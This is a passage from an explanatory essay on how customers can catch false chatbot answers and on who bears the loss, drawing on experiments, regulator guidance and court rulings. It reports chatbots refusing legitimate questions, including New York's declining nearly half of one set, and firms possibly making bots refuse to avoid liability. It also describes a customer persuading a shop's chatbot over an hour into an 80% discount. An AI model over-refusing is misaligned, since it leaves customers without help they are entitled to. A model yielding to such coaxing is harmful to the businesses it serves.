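The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges still helped because half of all answers were wrong, so anyone who checked one had an even chance of finding an error. Random hedging would not work for a shop whose chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them false. If it hedges 20 at random, customers who check all 20 will find only about two false answers, and the other eight may look safer because they have no hedge. If the hedges follow the model's real uncertainty, the 20 hedged answers might include eight of the ten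 false ones, and the same number of checks would catch four times as many errors. This is also why wording that matched the model's confidence helped people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

The phrase that introduces an answer also affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although the two phrases mean much the same. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. A company would have to test its wording on customers, because a phrase meant as a mild warning might reassure them.

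More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of confidence, with sources, or with neither. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, not whether an indicator would make a customer check an answer.

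Interviews with eight users suggest one reason for the small effect. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or based on its source. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. A customer who interprets "90% confident" this way has a reason not to check the company's returns page.

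### Reading the source instead of the explanation

Showing people the source text lets them judge a claim for themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as deceptive as possible. Participants saw each claim either alone or with ten paragraphs that software had retrieved from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, even for participants who didn't see the explanation.

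| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people did about equally well with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and only one minute with explanations. However, they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

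Showing people explanations for both sides protected them from ChatGPT's errors but lowered their accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. People given both passages and an explanation took as long as those given passages alone and were, if anything, worse at catching errors. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' later experiment with the fictional system Theta, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit.

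ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and the percentages in the table still held, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly from its explanations and 78% from passages. Relying on explanations would then be better on average, but people would still be very vulnerable to the chatbot's remaining errors.

People can also trust a passage too readily. In Si's experiment, those who read passages were more confident than those who read explanations, even when they misjudged a claim. For 18.5% of the claims, the retrieved paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed, and people did worse on those claims. A passage on the right subject can seem to answer a question when it doesn't. For example, the boot buyer might read a genuine paragraph about returns and not notice that it covers only full-price boots.

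Others assume an answer is right because it cites a source. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, so even those who looked were usually misled. One participant in the hedging experiment assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it.

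A shop can make such mistakes less likely by showing the one sentence that states the rule, along with the products and countries the rule covers. Placing this text inside the answer may also help, as Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it within the answer.

### "AI can make mistakes"

A company can put the same disclaimer under every answer at almost no cost, so customers can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. At best, it makes them more careful in general.

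Bo and colleagues tested several remedies, including a disclaimer encouraging people to verify the advice. On logic questions, the disclaimer was the only remedy that improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice. It had no such benefit when people estimated how many chickpeas were in a jar. This may be because people can find a flaw in an argument by rereading it, but can't count hidden chickpeas by looking harder at the jar. Similarly, customers can't tell whether a chatbot has stated a return period correctly unless they open the shop's terms.

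All three remedies made people rely less on bad advice, but also less on good advice. The third, which gave guidance without stating the answer directly, led people to trust their own judgment when they should, but they took significantly longer.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people about the placement of disclaimers. They read short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small text, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement made no significant difference. The 3.12 was for passages with no disclaimer. People were reporting moderate influence from a warning they hadn't seen, so the ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. Some participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and aware of its limits, and one said it increased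 their confidence in the information. A warning could plausibly backfire this way, but the survey can't show how common this is.

Neither study tracked whether customers looked up a rule after reading a disclaimer. A chatbot can also contradict its own disclaimer, as New York's did.

A more specific warning might do better. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. A shop could therefore show a notice only on questions its chatbot often gets wrong, such as questions about returning sale items bought abroad. Yazan and colleagues did not test such a notice, but customers could use it to see which answers are more likely to be wrong, which they can't do with a permanent disclaimer.

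### What a company can do before and after the answer

Companies can prevent some errors without relying on customers to notice them. The experiments above did not take place in working support channels, so the evidence for these safeguards comes from indirect measurements and from the failures at Air Canada and Cursor and in New York.

A company can let the model choose the relevant rule and have ordinary software display its exact wording, so the model can't change a number or drop an exception. This might help because models can make mistakes even with the right evidence. In Si's experiment, giving ChatGPT retrieved passages raised its accuracy at checking claims from 59.5% to 78.0%, but even when the passages contained all the necessary evidence, it was right only 80.4% of the time. Quoting removes errors a model makes when restating its evidence, but it doesn't help if the displayed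 rule is wrong or out of date. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and the claims were deliberately deceptive, so a current model answering from a clear returns page should do much better.

The drawback is that customers have to interpret the wording themselves. A shop can make this less of a problem by having an employee write short, approved answers to customers' most common questions, such as "You can return sale boots within 14 days of delivery for store credit."

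A chatbot can **hand questions to a person** when it is likely to get them wrong. How much this helps depends on how well the system picks the questions. If a shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a week and gets 50 wrong, it might instead pass the 100 with the least certain answers to employees, at a cost of $4 each. If the chatbot would have gotten 30 of those wrong, the shop pays about $13 for each false answer it prevents. If the system picks 100 questions at random, the chatbot would have gotten only about five wrong, and the shop pays $80 for each.

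A chatbot can answer each question twice and pass the question to a person when the answers disagree. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, this check cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, though it also lost some right answers. It should work best on guesses, because guesses vary. It will miss an error when both answers are copied from the same outdated page. The question also has to reach someone who can answer it, or the chatbot will only frustrate people.

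**Testing on past conversations.** A company can collect customers' past questions, have an employee write the correct answers, and rerun the whole set whenever the model, its instructions or the policy changes. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no false answers, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%.

A test set also needs to repeat the difficult questions. If a chatbot misstates a rule 5% of the time, it takes about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Because small changes in wording can alter the answer, as they did in New York, the set should include rephrased questions and questions with false premises. Longer conversations are harder to reuse because the customer's second message responds to what the old chatbot said. Simulated customers, like those in the tau-bench tests, avoid this problem.

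Old test questions can't cover a rule the shop introduced yesterday. Someone has to add new ones when the policy changes, which is also when the chatbot is most likely to give outdated answers.

**Logging and correction.** If a company saves each answer with the passages the model received, it can tell whether an error came from the search, the page or the model. It can then fix the cause and look for other customers who got the same false answer. Cursor's public correction within hours shows that a quick response is possible. But updating the chatbot, as Air Canada said it would, doesn't help customers who have already relied on the false answer. A company can warn those customers only if it has their contact details. Anonymous chats don't provide these, and collecting them means storing more personal data.

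### What a customer can do in a minute

The boot buyer can start by asking, "Which clause of the returns policy says that, and on which page?" She can then look for the rule on that page of the shop's own website. Checking the source is the step with the best support. In the small study that preceded the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues found 11 cases in which participants answered correctly although ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of these the participants had checked sources.

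Opening the cited page matters more than getting a citation, since a model can make up a citation as easily as a rule. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Cursor customers who searched the company's terms for the one-device rule would probably have found nothing, which would have been a good reason to write back before cancelling.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor way to catch false answers. In the same small study, participants retried the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

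Asking for one fact at a time may help more. In the first car experiment, all 11 people who queried the AI tool four or more times about the misleading pair got correct information and chose the right car. Of the 30 who queried it once, 23 chose the wrong one, and most of those had pasted in the whole question. This is only suggestive, because more careful people may have asked more. The boot buyer could ask separately how long she has, when the period starts and whether she will get cash or credit.

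She should also check that the page is current and covers the country where she bought the boots. The experiments did not test this step, but the out-of-date tax rates that Which? found and the false claim that the Ontario restaurant had closed support it. Including the country, the purchase date and the word "sale" in the question makes the chatbot more likely to find the right rule, though she still needs to check the page.

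Finally, she should save her question, the full reply, the date and the policy page. This preserves the evidence, as Moffatt's screenshot did, though it doesn't reveal a false answer. If the page contradicts the chatbot, or she can't find the rule, she should ask the shop to confirm it in writing before she posts the boots.

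## Who bears the loss when a customer acts on a false answer?

Suppose the boot buyer saved the chatbot's reply but did not check it. She mailed the boots back on day 30, and the shop refused to refund her $90. Whether she can recover the money depends mostly on where the false answer came from. If the shop's own chatbot told her she had 45 days, she has a good claim against the shop, though a much weaker one if she spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into saying it. If ChatGPT or an AI Overview gave her the false answer, the shop owes her nothing, and the company that made the AI probably owes her nothing either.

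### When a company's own chatbot misleads a customer

A small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, as it is for the rest of its website. The ruling is well known but carries little legal weight, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the airline defended itself poorly. Moffatt believed the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to decide what happens when a customer suspects that an answer is wrong.

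Courts elsewhere can still borrow the reasoning. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), of the law firm Webber Wentzel, argue in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that South African courts could plausibly do so. South African law already lets people sue for negligent misrepresentation, and a 2008 statute bans misleading statements to consumers. But no reported case there has involved an AI chatbot.

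In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), another law firm, DLA Piper, found no comparable US decision as of June. But under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a business that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defeat a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out much of Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The business can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the customer was partly to blame. For example, a shop might say that the boot buyer should have read its returns page.

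The most senior court to rule on a company's chatbot so far is the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company run by two doctors, falsely told visitors that the two were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition, and on 12 May 2026 the court ordered the company to stop. According to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper adds that it did so regardless of the data behind them. As of June, the decision was not final and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, according to the case summary in CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

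DLA Piper sees a possible trend towards strict liability in the Canadian and German decisions, under which a company pays for its chatbot's false statements however careful it has been. Neither decision goes quite that far. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might have a defence. Nobody sought compensation in the Hamm case. German courts can order a business to stop misleading people without finding it careless, but a patient who had paid for treatment relying on the false title would have to bring a separate claim.

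### What regulators can do

Few people will sue over $90, so much depends on regulators. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, set out its position on 9 March 2026 in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance covers software that answers customers' questions or handles their refunds. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what such software does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the software.

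The regulator asks businesses to take four steps:

- Tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Cursor's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam", would have been hard to square with this.
- Train the software to respect customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts, and test it before using it. It must not mislead people by what it leaves out, either.
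- Monitor its answers, with an experienced person regularly reviewing exchanges with customers. For refunds, the reviewer should check that the software has applied the right time limits and amounts.
- Refine it quickly when something goes wrong, especially if it deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers affected. For a retailer with sales of £20 million a year, the maximum fine would be £2 million, though a single wrong answer is unlikely to lead to a fine anywhere near that size. The guidance explains existing law but sets no acceptable error rate, so a shop whose chatbot is right 99% of the time can't use the guidance to tell whether it has done enough.

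On 20 October 2026, the administration of New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had closed the city's own unreliable chatbot, proposed rules for automated customer service. New York could become the first place in the country to protect consumers from chatbot "doom loops", according to Gold (2026) in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology handles all or substantially all of the communication. They would therefore also cover old-fashioned phone menus.

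New York City's proposed rules would make it a deceptive trade practice for companies not to disclose an automated system at the start of a conversation, according to the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it would also be deceptive to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to useless menus or give them irrelevant or erroneous information. If a business offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule, though the business could try to prove otherwise. An acceptable way to reach a person might be a single step, such as pressing 0, followed by an estimated waiting time. When no employee is free, the business could offer an alternative such as a callback.

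The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. A large company could easily pay a few of these, but the total could grow quickly if the city counted every misled customer as a separate violation. The word "repeatedly" may also exclude a customer who gets one clear, false answer and believes it. The rule fits an endless phone menu better than Moffatt's conversation, which lasted a few lines and seemed helpful.

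The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Sundaram reports that the starting date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then get time to adapt.

### When a customer talks the chatbot into a bargain

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article by Anastasia Hinojosa, retells a February 2026 post on a British legal advice forum about a small business whose chatbot had given a customer 80% off. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

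An anonymous post is the only evidence for this, and no court has ruled on it. If £8,000 was the full price, honouring the code would have meant selling the goods for £1,600.

The chatbot had no actual authority to give discounts because the owner had never allowed it to. But a business can also be bound through apparent authority, when it lets an agent appear entitled to act for it and a customer reasonably believes it. A shop assistant who tells a customer that the sale ends on Sunday may bind the shop even if the manager has told staff not to discuss dates. The appearance has to come from something the business did, such as putting the assistant behind the counter. Hinojosa argues that a company creates the same impression when it puts its branding on a chatbot and gives it an official customer service role, and that courts could apply this rule without treating software as a person.

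The argument is plausible, but the tribunal in Moffatt's case and the court in Hamm each treated the chatbot's words as the company's own, so neither had to decide what the chatbot had authority to do.

Either way, the customer has to have believed the offer. English law has long dealt with buyers who try to hold sellers to an obvious mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant a price per skin, which cut the price to about a third. The judge found that the buyer must have realized the mistake and refused to enforce the deal. The customer with the 80% code had even better reason to know. The offer took an hour to extract, which a shop's ordinary terms don't usually require, and the ordering system had already rejected the code.

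The size of the discount matters less than whether the customer asked what the terms were or worked to change them, and whether anything later should have made her doubt the answer. A customer who asks about offers and gets a code for 80% off a discontinued sofa may honestly think she has found a clearance sale, while one who gets 15% off by pretending to be the chatbot's supervisor knows that the offer isn't genuine. The boot buyer asked an ordinary question and got an ordinary answer, so both considerations favor her.

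The legal ground also affects how much a customer can recover. Suppose the boot buyer had asked about returns before buying. The shop's real rule allowed returns within 14 days for store credit.

| Legal ground | What she would have to show | What she could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The shop let the chatbot appear entitled to state its terms, and she reasonably believed it | The deal the chatbot promised: a $90 refund |
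| Negligent misrepresentation | The shop carelessly gave her false information, and she reasonably relied on it and lost money | What she would have had if the chatbot had told the truth |

If she had been told the truth and would still have bought the boots and returned them in time, she would have ended up with $90 in store credit, which is worth a little less to her than cash. If she would have bought from another shop instead, she has a better argument for getting her money back. In the original example, she asked after she had paid, so it is harder to argue that the 45 days were part of the sale, and misrepresentation is probably her better claim.

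This difference is large for the customer with the 80% code. Holding the shop to the promise would have saved that customer £6,400. A correct answer from the chatbot would have left the customer with neither the discount nor an order, which is roughly the customer's position after the owner returned the deposit.

### When a general assistant misstates the facts about a business

Stefanina's never promised the discounts that appeared in Google's AI Overviews and did not choose Google to speak for it, so neither ground would require it to honor them. The restaurant and its customers would have to seek a remedy from Google. A German court has now explained when a business can do so.

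On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating a series of false claims about two related publishers, which sell books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". One version of the AI Overview that followed began "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that had never taken place, and gave advice for victims.

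Google's AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. The first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

Under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine was liable for other people's pages only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate every page it lists. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this is indirect liability under German law, while someone who makes a false statement is directly liable for it.

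The Munich judges put Google in the second position. They considered the overview Google's own statement because it answered the question in new words, organized the material in its own way and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked. The judges also thought the old reasons for protection did not apply, because people can search the internet without an AI summary and Google can check a summary against its source pages.

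Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the listener could have found out it was false. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose readers may see a headline and never open the paper. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check all of its links. Browsing records show that very few users open the sources.

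The judges also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have had no effective remedy for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the false claims.

When the publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. The court did not decide whether a company must check a summary only after somebody complains, because these publishers had clearly complained.

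Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The publishers sued to stop the claims, so they received no compensation for lost sales. According to PPC Land, one complaint that the court rejected was about an alleged link to a debt collection agency. The court did not think the allegation was damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false.

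That limit matters for the restaurants and shops in AI Overviews. An accusation of fraud clearly harms a company's reputation, but a false report of a cheap pizza may not, even if it brings in angry customers. A false closing date falls between the two. Amanda Herrfort could easily have proved that Anna Mae's was open, but under German law she might still have had to persuade a court that the mistake harmed the restaurant's standing as a business.

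The ruling may be overturned. Google said in a statement of 11 June, added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final". PPC Land, writing in July or later, still described it as open to appeal. Other German courts have taken a similar approach. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false. Vetrugno adds that a Hamburg court has applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication. He expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the issue in the Hamm appeal, though that case concerns a company's own chatbot.

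### What the misled customer can claim

None of this compensates someone who believed the overview. The Munich case protects the businesses that Google's AI describes. A boot buyer who lost $90 because an AI Overview gave the wrong return period would need her own claim, and the usual legal grounds don't fit her situation well.

A customer who relied on a false answer from Google or OpenAI could sue for negligent misrepresentation, but she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care. Courts are cautious about this when the loss is purely financial, because one careless statement can reach an unlimited number of people. A shop that answers a customer's question about its own terms has a much closer relationship with her than a search engine has with its users. German law is stricter still. Under the Civil Code, someone who merely gives advice is not liable for losses that result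 from following it, unless a contract, a wrongful act or another law makes them liable.

Warnings and terms of use weaken her claim further. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, and the bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility". The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a person can be liable for a careless statement that causes financial loss, even without a contract, but that the bank's disclaimer protected it. Companies that run general assistants similarly warn that answers may be wrong. In their terms, they typically tell users not to rely on answers without checking them, and limit what the company will pay.

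Courts don't always enforce such terms against consumers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor hired by a mortgage lender carelessly missed a defect in a modest house. The House of Lords refused to let him rely on a disclaimer against the buyer, partly because surveyors knew that most such buyers relied on their reports. British and EU law now also prevent a business from enforcing an unfair term against a consumer. The boot buyer could argue that Google knows its users rarely open the links. Google could answer that she paid nothing for the overview and could have checked the shop's website in a minute, whereas a house buyer would have to pay for a second survey. Google's argument seems stronger when the false answer is about a return period, though a court might see it differently if someone had paid for an assistant sold as a reliable adviser.

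A company that puts a disclaimer under its chatbot is in a weaker position, because it offers the chatbot as the place to ask about its rules. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let a standard disclaimer override the trust that the company's branding invites. The Munich judges noted that nothing in the overviews hinted they might be unreliable. They did not say whether a prominent warning would have changed the result, but their point about usefulness suggests that a general warning might not have.

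The EU's new product liability directive won't help the boot buyer either, because it excludes purely financial loss, such as a refund lost by missing a deadline. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of personal data. Someone injured by a chatbot's defective advice on mixing cleaning products might have a claim that included lost wages, because those losses follow from an injury.

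Makers of defective products have to pay however careful they were, but physical injury limits how many people can claim. Without the exclusion, the same rule would cover every bad purchase, missed deadline and wasted journey, and a single error in a widely used assistant could produce millions of small claims. The exclusion is still hard on the boot buyer, because she may have nobody to claim from, and $90 would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time to find out.

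### Should the business that runs the chatbot pay?

There is a strong case for making a business pay when its own chatbot misleads a customer. The business chose the chatbot, can test it and knows its real policies, while the customer usually can't tell a true answer from a false one. Hinojosa adds that if a business could disown its chatbot's promises, it would save money on staff while its customers paid for the mistakes.

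Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year that employees would have answered at $4 each, saving the shop up to $40,000. If 50 of its answers each cost a customer $60, the total loss is $3,000. A shop that has to cover this loss still saves up to $37,000, and it has good reason to spend $1,000 on tests that would prevent half of the errors, because they would save it $1,500. If the customers bear the loss, the shop gains only goodwill from the same tests.

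The main objection to liability is that it will discourage companies from using chatbots or make them spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa replies that the law already holds businesses responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts, and that liability encourages them to improve accuracy. This is a good answer for a large company, but it is less convincing for a small shop that rents its chatbot from a supplier, can't change the model, may not know how to test it, and could lose several years of savings to one expensive error.

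The shop could ask the supplier to cover such losses, but it has little bargaining power, and the supplier's standard contract may well limit what the supplier has to pay. It still makes sense for the shop to pay the customer first, since she has no contract with the supplier and may not know who it is. A law that stopped suppliers from excluding responsibility for their own defects would then put the loss on the company best able to fix the model. The shop would still be responsible for losses caused by an outdated returns page. When courts refuse to enforce obvious mistakes, they also protect small businesses from the worst bargains without affecting honest customers.

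Liability could make chatbots less useful. A company that pays for false answers but not for unhelpful ones may tell its chatbot to refuse difficult questions. Auditors found that New York's chatbot declined nearly half of one set of questions it was meant to answer. A customer asking at midnight whether she can still cancel an order may be better off getting an answer that is right 98% of the time than being told to phone in the morning.

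Private claims also do little about false refusals, because customers seldom discover them. A company could therefore reduce its legal bills by making its chatbot refuse more often, without making it more accurate. Only someone who tests the answers or reads the logs would notice, which is a good argument for the regular review that the Competition and Markets Authority asks for.

Making a general assistant's owner pay for every loss is harder to justify. The assistant answers questions, often for free, about millions of businesses whose rules the owner doesn't control. The owner might respond to liability by having it refuse all questions about small shops. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence, and the judges did not accept the claim.

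A duty to correct errors after a complaint would cost much less than verifying every return period in advance. Once a shop had reported a false one, the company would have to fix the answer promptly or pay for the losses that followed. Chanel Bush spent weeks arguing with a chatbot about whether her bookshop existed. Under such a rule, she could have sent Google one message, and Google would have had a financial reason to act on it.
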